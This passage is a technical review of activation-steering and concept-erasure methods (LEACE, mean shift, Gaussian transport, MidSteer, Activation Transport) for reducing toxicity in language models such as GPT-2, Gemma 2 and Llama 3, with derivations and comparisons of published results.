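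Both goals nevertheless rest on the same mathematical condition, affine guardedness. Activations are affinely guarded against a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, where the loss is convex, like squared error. This is true exactly when the two classes have the same mean. To prove that equal means are sufficient, consider the score a linear predictor gives each activation. If the class means are equal, the average score is the same for both classes. Under a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never increases the expected loss. The result is a constant guess, so no linear predictor can do better than the best one.

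Singh and colleagues paraphrase the condition as meaning that no linear classifier can beat chance, which is too strong. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a linear score can still help rank items from the two classes when their means are equal. Suppose that along some direction the toxic activations are −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the non-toxic ones are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are 0, but a classifier that labels every positive value toxic is right in six cases out of eight.

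Many maps satisfy the condition. One of them sends every activation to zero, which also destroys everything else the model has worked out about the text. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from the research group EleutherAI, is the affine map that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change:

a′ = a − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (a − m).

Here m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the two classes combined. The formula subtracts m from the activation and rescales the result so that the combined activations have the same spread in every direction, a step called whitening. The projection P then picks out the component along the line between the two rescaled class means. LEACE undoes the rescaling of this component and subtracts it from the original activation.

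In the earlier example, the toxic mean was (4, 1) and the non-toxic mean was (1, 3). With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, LEACE moves both means to the midpoint, (2.5, 2), so non-toxic activations move towards the toxic ones. Singh and colleagues' steering function changes only the toxic activations, moving their mean to the non-toxic mean, (1, 3).

The point at which the two groups' means are matched matters little for a classifier trained on the changed activations. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict 28 professions from GPT-2's activations on biographies, and measured how much the rate of correct predictions for each profession differed between men and women. The gap was 0.168 before any change, 0.093 after LEACE and 0.094 after a mean shift from male to female. The point does matter in text generation, because the model's output layer is already trained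 and responds differently to activations in different regions of the space.

### Deriving the two maps

The argument for the mean shift, that identical moves cost least, also shows when it is the only solution. For any affine map Wa + b that equalises the means, the average squared displacement of the toxic activations is

|mₜ − mₛ|² + trace((W − I) Σₛ (W − I)ᵀ).

The trace is never negative. If the toxic activations vary in every direction, the trace is zero only when W is the identity matrix I, which gives the mean shift. If there are fewer comments than coordinates, the recorded activations do not vary in some directions. W is unconstrained in those directions, so the mean shift is only the simplest of many solutions.

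At about the same time, EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* presented a similar result for erasure that uses the true label of each text. It warns that such edits can make a concept easier to detect by nonlinear means. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 on non-toxic text and 0.8 on toxic text. Shifting only the toxic values by −0.3 equalises the means, but toxic text now produces −0.3 or 0.7, so the coordinate reveals the class with certainty. Singh and colleagues change only the last activation, so no later layer in their experiment could use this difference.

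The mean-and-covariance map has to satisfy an additional constraint, WΣₛWᵀ = Σₜ. The average squared displacement then becomes

|mₜ − mₛ|² + trace(Σₛ) + trace(Σₜ) − 2 trace(WΣₛ).

Only the last term depends on W, so the map that moves activations the least is the one with the largest trace(WΣₛ). The candidates are the matrices Σₜ^(1/2) Q Σₛ^(−1/2), where Q is any rotation or reflection. The trace is largest when Q makes W symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and this W is the Gaussian transport map.

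The proof in the paper's appendix ends with the remark that "the objective is actually irrelevant" because the constraints alone determine the solution. Singh's master's thesis, *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models* (2025), repeats the remark unchanged. It is wrong even for a single coordinate. If both classes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, W = 1 and W = −1 both satisfy the constraints, with average squared displacements of 0 and 4 respectively. In two or more dimensions there are infinitely many solutions, including the sign reversal in the earlier two-coordinate example, which had an average squared displacement of 4, compared with 1.6 for the optimal map.

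The objective does its work a few lines earlier in the same proof. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

Z + Zᵀ = I − W⁻¹,

where Z holds the multipliers for the covariance constraint. A matrix plus its own transpose is always symmetric, so W must be symmetric too. That still leaves several candidates, since the sign reversal is also symmetric, and only a comparison of costs rules out those with negative eigenvalues. The appendix instead confirms that its formula satisfies the covariance constraint, which is true of every candidate. The formula itself is correct, because its W meets Knott and Smith's condition.

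Matching the covariances also reduces clustering among toxic activations, which can persist after a mean shift because the shift doesn't change their covariance. Under the mean-and-covariance map, the average squared distance between two moved toxic activations equals that between a moved toxic activation and a non-toxic one, since both are 2 trace(Σₜ). In the test on biographies, this map lowered the gender gap to 0.070, compared with 0.094 for the mean shift, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 66.0%. In an experiment on dialect bias in tweets, the two maps did about equally well.

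### The experiment

For the toxicity test, Singh and colleagues fitted the maps on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, using the last layer's activation at the last token of each comment. They then used GPT-2 Large to continue 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured toxicity as Gehman and colleagues had, with 25 continuations per prompt.

At every token, the program compares the current activation with the two class means and applies the map only if the activation is closer to the toxic mean. Singh and colleagues found that this rule controlled the output better than trained classifiers did. However, the rule is discontinuous, so two nearby activations can end up far apart. For example, if the toxic mean is (4, 1) and the non-toxic mean is (1, 3), the mean shift moves an activation at (2.6, 2) to (−0.4, 4) but leaves one at (2.4, 2) where it is. Some activations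 from toxic text are also closer to the non-toxic mean, so the rule leaves them unchanged. The guarantees about means and covariances assume that the class of each activation is known perfectly, so they hold only approximately here.

The mean shift is easy to interpret because it is applied at the last layer. GPT-2's output layer multiplies the activation by a matrix to give each token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed vector to the activation therefore adds a fixed amount to each token's score. If the shift lowers a swear word's score by 2 and leaves a harmless word's score unchanged, the odds of the swear word against the harmless one fall by a factor of about 7.4 (e²) in any context. The mean-and-covariance map also multiplies the activation by W, so its effect on a token's score depends on the context.

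### How much toxicity each map removed

The table shows results for selective application and for an additional test in which Singh and colleagues applied the maps to every activation. Fixed-text perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Generation perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity | Distinct 1-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
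| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 | 0.58 |
| Mean shift, selective | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 | 0.58 |
| Mean and covariance, selective | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 0.54 |
| Mean shift, all activations | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 | 0.59 |
| Mean and covariance, all activations | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 | 0.56 |

Without steering, about 2,500 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The selective mean shift reduced this to about 1,600, and the selective mean-and-covariance map reduced it to about 900. The covariance correction also raised both perplexities further and made the text more repetitive. For example, one steered sample in the paper contains the phrase "climate science science science".

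The case for transport looks weaker in light of the two mean-shift results. Applied to every activation, the mean shift reduced the toxicity probability to 0.11, close to the 0.09 of the selective mean-and-covariance map. It had slightly lower expected maximum toxicity (0.28 against 0.29) and WikiText-2 perplexity (23.65 against 24.2), but higher generation perplexity. Adding a fixed vector everywhere therefore did almost as well as applying the Gaussian transport map selectively. Singh and colleagues report only full-strength results, so it is unclear whether a somewhat stronger mean shift would have closed the remaining gap.

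The mean-and-covariance map removed the most toxicity when it acted on every activation, but it also raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 22.6 to 54.0, so Singh and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison. The increase makes sense because W is designed to make the spread of toxic activations match that of non-toxic ones, and it distorts activations that already have the right spread. In the two-coordinate example, the threefold stretch that raises the toxic variance along (1, −1) from 0.2 to 1.8 would raise the non-toxic variance from 1.8 to 16.2. The mean shift also moves non-toxic activations too far, but it preserves the differences between them, and perplexity rose by only about one point.

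The selective rule protects ordinary text, but it also limits detoxification. Dropping the rule cut the toxicity probability of the mean-and-covariance map from 0.09 to 0.03, so much of the remaining toxicity must have come from steps where the rule had left the activation unchanged. Later researchers have replaced this nearest-mean rule with learned ones.

### Comparison with older methods

Singh and colleagues compare their maps with six earlier methods, using figures from *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023). The first two columns of figures give expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability.

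| Method | What it requires | Max. toxicity | Toxicity prob. | Generation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | A toxicity classifier and gradients during generation | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | Further training of the whole model | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| GeDi | A smaller model trained on labeled text | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.12 |
| UDDIA | A toxicity classifier and gradients during generation | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.83 |
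| Goodtriever | Two searchable stores of labeled text | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 |
| DExperts | Two further language models | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |
| Mean shift, selective | One vector and the class means | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Mean and covariance, selective | One matrix, one vector and the class means | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) continues the training of GPT-2 Large on non-toxic web pages. Its results are very close to those of the selective mean-and-covariance map, which needs no training of the model. GeDi uses a smaller language model trained to write toxic or non-toxic text depending on a control code. It compares each candidate token's probability under the two codes and favours tokens that are more probable under the non-toxic code. GeDi's figures are for the larger GPT-2 XL, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier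 to adjust activations during generation. UDDIA is similar, but it changes the biases (constant terms) in some layers instead.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of a language model on non-toxic text (the expert) and another on toxic text (the anti-expert). All three models process the same text, and the score of each token becomes

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. A token gains if the expert finds it likelier than the anti-expert does. The mean shift in the last layer has the same form, except that it replaces z⁺ − z⁻ with a list of fixed numbers. DExperts recalculates the difference for each context, so it can penalise a word in a quarrel and leave it alone in a news report. This is probably one reason why it removes far more toxicity with a smaller rise in generation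 perplexity.

DExperts is slower than plain GPT-2 Large because it runs three models. Pozzobon and colleagues measured 0.0334 seconds per continuation for DExperts and 0.0107 for GPT-2 Large, an increase of 212%. Their own method, Goodtriever, uses the same formula but gets z⁺ and z⁻ from stored text. It searches about 42 million tokens of non-toxic comments and 9 million of toxic ones for passages whose activations resemble those of the current text, and checks which words came next. This takes 77% longer than plain GPT-2. Much smaller stores, with about 0.6 million toxic and 0.9 million non-toxic tokens, gave the same toxicity figures. The mean-and-covariance map adds about 1.6 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.2% of the work GPT-2 Large already does.

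Singh and colleagues argue that the older methods all need either fine-tuning or gradients during generation, while theirs needs neither. This is true of most of the older methods in the table, but Goodtriever also needs neither. They also describe the mean-and-covariance map applied to all activations as the strongest method. It has the lowest expected maximum toxicity, at 0.17 against 0.21 for DExperts, but its toxicity probability is 0.03, higher than the 0.02 for DExperts.

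Changes in Perspective API add some uncertainty, although Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the older methods' saved outputs to allow for them. The changes probably explain most of the difference between the toxicity probability of 0.25 here and the 0.48 that Gehman and colleagues measured for GPT-2 in 2020. Model size is unlikely to explain it, since Pozzobon and colleagues found almost the same value for three sizes of GPT-2. Singh and colleagues apparently took their figures for unsteered GPT-2 Large from Pozzobon and colleagues as well, since all of them match exactly. If Perspective became more lenient after this rescoring but before Singh and colleagues scored their own outputs, both maps look somewhat better than they should against the older methods and unsteered GPT-2. The comparison between the two maps would be unaffected if their outputs were scored together.

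Singh and colleagues suggest two reasons why their maps perform worse than the best methods. First, they fitted the maps on the last tokens of complete comments but applied them at every step of an unfinished sentence, where activations may follow a different distribution. Second, affine maps cannot follow a curved boundary between toxic and non-toxic activations. Their experiment does not separate these explanations from each other, or from the effects of the selective rule and of intervening only at the last layer.

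### What MidSteer proves about steering and erasure

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, returned to the relation between steering and erasure. They prove that a standard form of steering is a special case of LEACE. The steering in question is different from the mean shift. It removes an activation's component along s, a vector of length 1 that points from one class mean to the other:

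a′ = a − (a · s)s.

The proof assumes that the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Then m is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, so the LEACE formula reduces to a − Pa, where P projects onto s. Real activations violate this assumption because they cluster around a large nonzero vector, as Jorgensen and colleagues observed. Suppose the non-toxic mean lies at 9 along s and the toxic mean at 11. Removing the component along s moves every activation to 0 in that direction, far from both classes. If only the mean violates the assumption, LEACE moves them to 10, midway between the classes.

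Subtracting the component twice turns the activation into its mirror image, which should replace a concept with its opposite. Gaintseva and colleagues show that this too is optimal for standardised activations. For the general case they derive LEACE-Switch, which reverses the covariance between activations and class labels with the least average squared change. However, the same operation also makes non-toxic activations toxic. The researchers saw this kind of reversal when they tried to turn horses into motorcycles in stories by the language model Qwen 2.5. When they asked for a story about a motorcycle, the mirror version of standard steering produced one about an old stallion named Max.

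Their own method, MidSteer, works in one direction only. Let x be an activation after subtracting the mean and whitening, and let u₁ and u₂ be the directions that distinguish the source concept and the target concept from other text. For a single pair of concepts, MidSteer computes

x′ = x + β ((x · u₁)/|u₁|²)(u₂ − u₁),

and then undoes the whitening and adds the mean back. At β = 1 it removes the component along u₁ and adds the same multiple of u₂. Without a target concept u₂ is zero, and the formula becomes LEACE. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that, among affine maps that give the activations the desired covariance with the concept labels, this one changes them least. Unlike the mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues, it makes no attempt to match the whole shape of the target cloud. It also treats every activation by the same formula, so developers can build it into the model's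 weights and it adds no running time. A selective rule makes that impossible, because the program has to check each activation first.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested a switch from toxicity to helpfulness on Llama 2 7B Chat, applying it after every attention step. They used toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the outputs with Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.371 without steering and 0.281 with MidSteer at β = 5, a reduction of about 24%. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. The lowest toxicity score with LEACE-Switch was 0.344. Standard steering at β = 5 raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380. It also lowered the score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11, while MidSteer kept it at 8.48.

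These results are weak evidence about how MidSteer compares with optimal transport. The theorem covers MidSteer at β = 1, but the best toxicity score came from a setting five times as strong. The standard steering method in the comparison is the projection formula with a multiplier, so the test doesn't include the mean shift or the mean-and-covariance map.

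## Activation Transport on Gemma 2 and Llama 3

Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives every coordinate its own small map and applies these maps in dozens of places throughout the model. The mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues is instead one large matrix that acts on the last activation of an older model. The main version of AcT, Linear-AcT, replaces a coordinate's value a with ωa + β, where ω is a slope and β a constant. A simpler version, Mean-AcT, fixes the slope at 1, which makes it a mean shift. The two versions are otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the slope.

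### Fitting a line to sorted values

AcT starts from the token-averaged activations of a few hundred toxic sentences and as many non-toxic ones, so each coordinate has n toxic values and n non-toxic values. The program sorts the two lists. Write a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ for the sorted toxic values and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ for the sorted non-toxic ones. The quantile map would send each aᵢ exactly to bᵢ. Linear-AcT uses the straight line that comes closest to doing so, measured by average squared error. This is an ordinary regression of the b values on the a values, with the solution

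ω = Σ(aᵢ − mₛ)(bᵢ − mₜ) / Σ(aᵢ − mₛ)², β = mₜ − ωmₛ.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by n shows what the slope means. The top becomes the covariance of the two sorted lists, which equals rσₛσₜ, where r is their correlation. The bottom becomes σₛ². Therefore

ω = r × σₜ/σₛ.

The one-dimensional Gaussian map has slope σₜ/σₛ, and Linear-AcT is the same map with that slope multiplied by r. Because both lists are in ascending order, r is never negative, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only if one list is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most coordinates have a distribution with a single peak, which suggests that r is usually close to 1.

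The earlier example, with toxic activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and non-toxic activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, shows the effect of an outlier, 10. The slope is the ratio of the standard deviations (0.316) times r (0.885), or 0.28. The line 0.28a + 0.38 sends the toxic activations to 0.66, 0.94, 1.22 and 3.18. Their mean is now 1.5, the same as the non-toxic mean, but their standard deviation is 0.99, compared with 1.12 for the non-toxic activations.

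The fitted line falls short of the target's spread but fits the target more closely than the Gaussian map does. A rising line keeps the activations in order, so the optimal matching between the moved activations and the target pairs values of equal rank. The regression's mean squared error therefore equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance that remains after the move, and no other rising line leaves a smaller distance. In the example, the squared distance starts at 13. The mean shift reduces it to 6.75, the Gaussian map to 0.29 and the fitted line to 0.27.

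The conference version of the paper has the correct slope formula for implementing the method. In the 2024 preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly put the b values in the denominator, which would give a slope of 2.8 here, ten times too steep.

The maps take up little memory. Gemma 2 2B has 52 normalisation steps that follow an attention or MLP step, and steering all their outputs takes 119,808 lines, or 0.91 MB. A developer can merge a line into the model's weights if the strength is fixed in advance and the line directly follows a linear layer. Steering then takes no extra time.

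### Staying inside the observed range

Few sentences produce extreme values, so the ends of a fitted line are based on little data. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore leave a coordinate unchanged if its value falls outside the range of toxic values in the sample. They consider this important when toxic values cluster more tightly than non-toxic ones, because the slope then tends to exceed 1 and the line would push extreme values even further out. They describe such clustering as typical when the aim is to remove a concept.

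The restriction creates a jump at each end of the range. In the example above, an activation of 10 moves to 3.18, but one of 10.1 is unchanged. Activations outside the range may be common, because the range comes from sentence averages while the map acts on single tokens, which vary more. If every comment had 25 independent tokens with Gaussian values, the averages would have a fifth of the spread of single tokens, and the range of 500 such averages would contain fewer than half of all single-token values. Tokens in the same comment are not independent, so the real share is probably larger.

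Rodríguez and colleagues tested progressively wider ranges on Gemma 2 2B, from the middle fifth of the toxic values to the whole number line. Wider ranges removed more toxicity. Among the settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point, the full observed range gave Linear-AcT its lowest toxicity. Removing the restriction raised perplexity further. The restriction prevents merging the maps into the weights, because a map with jumps is not a single line. It also doubles the storage, to about 1.8 MB for Gemma, which is still negligible.

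### Fitting one layer at a time

AcT fits its maps layer by layer, from first to last, to account for the effect of early changes on later layers. After fitting and applying the maps for one layer, it runs the sentences through the model again and fits the next layer's maps to the new activations. This takes about twice as much computation as fitting all the maps to the unsteered model. Early maps are still fitted without considering how later layers process their output, whereas *LinEAS* (2025), also from Apple, trains the maps of all layers together.

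Suppose the toxic average in some coordinate is 2, the non-toxic average is 0, and the next layer passes both on unchanged. Two mean shifts fitted separately would each subtract 2, so the toxic average would end up at −2. Refitting the second shift after applying the first can prevent this, but only if the non-toxic activations stay where they were. Rodríguez and colleagues define the procedure so that both groups pass through the earlier maps. After the first shift the averages are 0 and −2, the difference is still 2, and the second map subtracts 2 again. Refitting therefore changes a mean shift only where the layers in between are nonlinear, or where the range restriction leaves some activations unchanged.

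In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which only the toxic activations pass through the earlier maps. In the example, both averages are then 0 at the second map, so it changes nothing. The two research groups also report different gains from refitting. The table gives the share of outputs the toxicity classifier flagged, first with maps fitted separately and then with maps fitted in order. The figures from Rodríguez and colleagues are for normalisation outputs in Gemma and attention outputs in Llama.

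| | Rodríguez and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Mean-AcT | 0.62% → 0.54% | 1.12% → 0.68% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Linear-AcT | 0.65% → 0.56% | 0.95% → 1.00% |
| Llama 3 8B, Mean-AcT | 1.40% → 1.38% | 1.78% → 1.21% |
| Llama 3 8B, Linear-AcT | 1.38% → 1.35% | 1.87% → 1.68% |

All four gains in the first column are small enough to be chance. In the second column, refitting clearly helped the mean shift on both models but did little for Linear-AcT. Refitting the mean shift also raised Wikipedia perplexity, from 14.53 to 14.92 on Gemma and from 9.36 to 9.83 on Llama. The difference in procedure may explain why the mean shift gained more in the second study, but the studies differ in other ways, and neither tested this directly.

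### Earlier methods as straight lines

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that most earlier steering methods are special cases of their framework, because each replaces a coordinate a with ωa + β, with slope ω and constant β. Their toxicity experiment includes two of these methods, ITI and AurA.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed ITI to make models answer questions more truthfully. An attention step consists of several parallel units called heads. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each head to tell true answers from false ones and kept the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. While the model writes, ITI shifts the outputs of these heads by

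ασθ,

where θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the strength. The direction can come from the classifier's weights (ITI-C) or from the difference between the class means (ITI-M). The truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best α and advise users to find it by trial and error.

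AurA reduces the output of neurons that respond to toxic text. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treat each neuron outside the attention steps as a toxicity detector. They recorded its highest value on each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and calculated its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. For neurons above that level, AurA multiplies the output by

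1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5),

so it silences a perfect detector and halves the output of one with an AUROC of 0.75. AurA has no strength setting. It cut the toxicity of Mistral 7B by a factor of 2.2 and raised its Wikipedia perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. Suau and colleagues had also tried setting the best detectors to zero. In the model MPT-7B, this raised both perplexity and toxicity once it covered more than about 2,000 neurons.

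The next table restates the framework's main cases and adds a column showing whether each method moves the toxic mean to the non-toxic mean. RePE recomputes its shift for every input from a pair of prompts. EAST steers language-model agents. Det, an older method from Apple, holds neurons at their average value on text that contains the desired concept. Rodríguez and colleagues list Det under the name of the variant that sets neurons to zero.

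| Method | Slope ω | Constant β | Matches the target mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts | Only roughly |
| RePE | 1 | Difference between two prompts, recomputed per input | Only roughly |
| CAA, ITI-M, Mean-AcT | 1 | mₜ − mₛ | Yes |
| ITI-C | 1 | Direction from a classifier | Not in general |
| EAST | 1 | About mₜ | Only if mₛ is near 0 |
| AurA | Between 0 and 1 | 0 | Not in general |
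| Det | 0 | mₜ | Yes, but all values become equal |
| Linear-AcT | rσₜ/σₛ | mₜ − ωmₛ | Yes, and nearly matches the spread |

All of these are straight lines, and any rising line is the optimal map between the distribution it starts from and the distribution it produces. The distribution it produces need not match the non-toxic activations. AurA, for example, chooses its scaling factor from how well a neuron separates the classes, without using where the non-toxic values lie. Consider a neuron whose values have a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, with a toxic mean of 4 and a non-toxic mean of 2. Its AUROC is about 0.92, so AurA multiplies its output by 0.16 and moves the toxic mean to 0.63, well below the non-toxic mean. If the two means were 14 and 12, the AUROC and the factor would be the same, and the toxic mean would move to 2.2, almost ten units below the non-toxic mean.

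CAA, ITI-M and Mean-AcT match the means, but each is a complete transport map only if the toxic and non-toxic values have the same spread and shape. The framework is therefore most useful as a common notation, which makes it clear that nearly all earlier methods left the slope at 1 and differed only in how they chose the constant.

λ has the same meaning for every mean shift, so AcT's bounded strength does not set it apart from these methods either. CAA at λ = 1 matches the means just as Mean-AcT does. In practice, CAA usually takes activations from the last token and acts on one layer, while Mean-AcT averages over tokens, acts on many layers and refits its maps in order. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, CAA and Mean-AcT without refitting gave almost the same results, with 1.20% and 1.12% of outputs flagged on Gemma and 1.82% and 1.78% on Llama.

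### How much toxicity AcT removed

The main experiment uses the set-up described earlier, with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in each of five runs. The results are for each method at the place in the model where it worked best. If a method has a strength setting, the results use the strength that reduced toxicity the most while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most one point.

| | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by judge | Wikipedia perplexity | Generation perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
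|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0% |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
| ActAdd | 5.57% | 15.73% | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5% |
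| AurA | 1.90% | 8.12% | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5% |
| ITI-C | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

Linear-AcT reduced the share of outputs flagged as toxic about 7.5-fold on Gemma and 4.3-fold on Llama. On Gemma, it also raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81 and generation perplexity by 1.31, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points. The corresponding changes on Llama were about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 points. AurA reduced toxicity less than the AcT methods but left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged on both models.

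Mean-AcT, the mean shift, did just as well as Linear-AcT. Over the five runs on Gemma, the classifier flagged about 27 of 5,000 texts with Mean-AcT and 28 with Linear-AcT. On Llama it flagged about 69 and 68. ITI-C had more flagged texts, about 37 on Gemma and 80 on Llama, but chance alone would fairly often produce gaps of this size. The judge flagged more texts than the classifier, so its counts give a somewhat sharper comparison. By those counts, both AcT methods beat ITI-C on Gemma, but only Mean-AcT did on Llama.

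On Gemma, the mean shift also raised Wikipedia perplexity less than Linear-AcT did, by 0.23 compared with 0.81. Linear-AcT's slope may be responsible for the larger increase. AcT does not single out toxic activations, so Linear-AcT also changes the spread of ordinary ones. The mean-and-covariance map did the same on GPT-2 Large when Singh and colleagues applied it to every activation.

A summary by Rodríguez and colleagues on Apple's website gives the 7.5-fold and 4.3-fold reductions next to the results for ActAdd, AurA and ITI-C, but omits the results for the mean shift. A reader could easily conclude that matching the spread explains the difference in results.

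Linear-AcT achieves its mathematical aim of matching the distribution of toxic activations to that of non-toxic ones in each coordinate. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the distributions of individual coordinates before and after steering, and the moved toxic values overlapped well with the non-toxic ones. They chose these coordinates by a score that is high where the line fits badly, so the overlap elsewhere is probably at least as good. ITI-C's shift left visible mismatches. On these two models, however, a closer match in each coordinate did not make the output less toxic.

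The slope in Linear-AcT made the outputs slightly more varied than those of Mean-AcT. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each output overlaps with the others, so lower is more varied. It was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI-C. The standard deviations were between 0.002 and 0.003, so the difference between the two AcT methods is probably real.

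Other researchers have since rerun both versions of AcT as baselines for their own methods. In the figures from Nguyen and colleagues given above, the mean shift reduces toxicity more than Linear-AcT on both models when both versions use maps fitted in order. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* also reports less toxicity with the mean shift, with 0.50% of outputs flagged by the classifier against 0.92% for Linear-AcT on Gemma, and 0.72% against 1.04% on Llama. On the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, however, the mean shift raised the share from 3.26% without steering to 3.64%, while Linear-AcT lowered it to 0.78%. On Qwen 2.5 32B, Linear-AcT lowered the share only from 3.72% to 3.14%.

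### What full strength means in practice

The one-point limit on the rise in Wikipedia perplexity affects the comparison by determining which strengths are eligible. One point is about 7% of Gemma's original perplexity but 11% of Llama's, so the limit allows proportionally more damage to Llama. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of damage. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied the mean shift to Llama's MLP outputs, perplexity rose by 0.84, within the limit, but MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.7%. They also chose the strength and place of intervention using the same toxicity scores they report, which probably makes every method with such settings, including ITI-C and ActAdd, look better than it is.

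The main table reports both AcT methods at λ = 1. Rodríguez and colleagues see this as support for the theory, in which λ = 1 carries the toxic distribution to the non-toxic one. But the mean shift also did best at λ = 1, although it matches only the means. And on Gemma, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 used 0.81 of the permitted point, so the rule left little room for a higher λ. On Llama's MLP outputs, the best eligible strengths were 0.9 for the mean shift and 0.8 for Linear-AcT.

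An experiment on adding topics gives better evidence that Linear-AcT works best near λ = 1. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from general sentences to sentences about one of seven subjects, such as football or clouds, and generated 500 texts with Gemma at each strength. With Linear-AcT, the subject appeared most often at λ of about 1, in a median of 87% of texts. At higher strengths, the texts became less fluent and strayed from the subject. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5 and ITI-C at about 5. The best strength for the mean shift therefore changed with the task, while Linear-AcT's stayed near 1.

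A stable default strength saves developers from having to search for the best one. For ITI-C, the best strength in the toxicity tests ranged from 1 to 13, depending on the model and where in the model it was applied. For toxicity on Gemma and Llama, however, using the mean shift at λ = 1 would also have avoided the search.

### Where to apply the maps, and how to average

The table below shows how the share of flagged outputs depends on which outputs the method changes, with the best eligible strength in brackets.

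| | ITI-C | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, attention | 0.74% (8) | 1.06% (1) | 0.90% (1) |
| Gemma, normalisation | 3.08% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 0.56% (1) |
| Gemma, MLP | 4.50% (1) | 1.30% (1) | 1.30% (1) |
| Llama, attention | 1.60% (3) | 1.38% (1) | 1.35% (1) |
| Llama, MLP | 5.62% (1) | 2.10% (0.9) | 2.23% (0.8) |

ITI-C works well only on attention outputs, the kind of activation it was designed for. When applied to MLP outputs, it had almost no effect on toxicity in Llama and slightly raised it in Gemma. Both AcT methods reduced toxicity by more than half everywhere. The slope cannot explain this robustness, since the mean-shift method is also robust without fitting one. It more likely comes from features the two methods share, such as fitting the maps in order and averaging over tokens.

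Intervening on normalisation outputs gave the lowest toxicity on Gemma. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that this is because normalisation keeps activations in a reasonable range. A simpler possible explanation is that these maps act at more points in the model. Gemma normalises the output of every attention step and every MLP step before adding it to the residual stream, so maps placed there correct both kinds of output, at 52 points, while maps on attention outputs alone act at 26. Attention outputs may still be the better choice for limiting the loss in general performance. With Linear-AcT applied to them, 0.90% of generated texts were still flagged as toxic, but Wikipedia perplexity rose by only 0.23 and generation perplexity by 0.56, and MMLU accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about half the loss at the normalisation outputs.

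The method for reducing a sentence to one value per coordinate affects the model's general ability more than its toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues compared four such methods for Linear-AcT on Gemma 2 2B, all at λ = 1.

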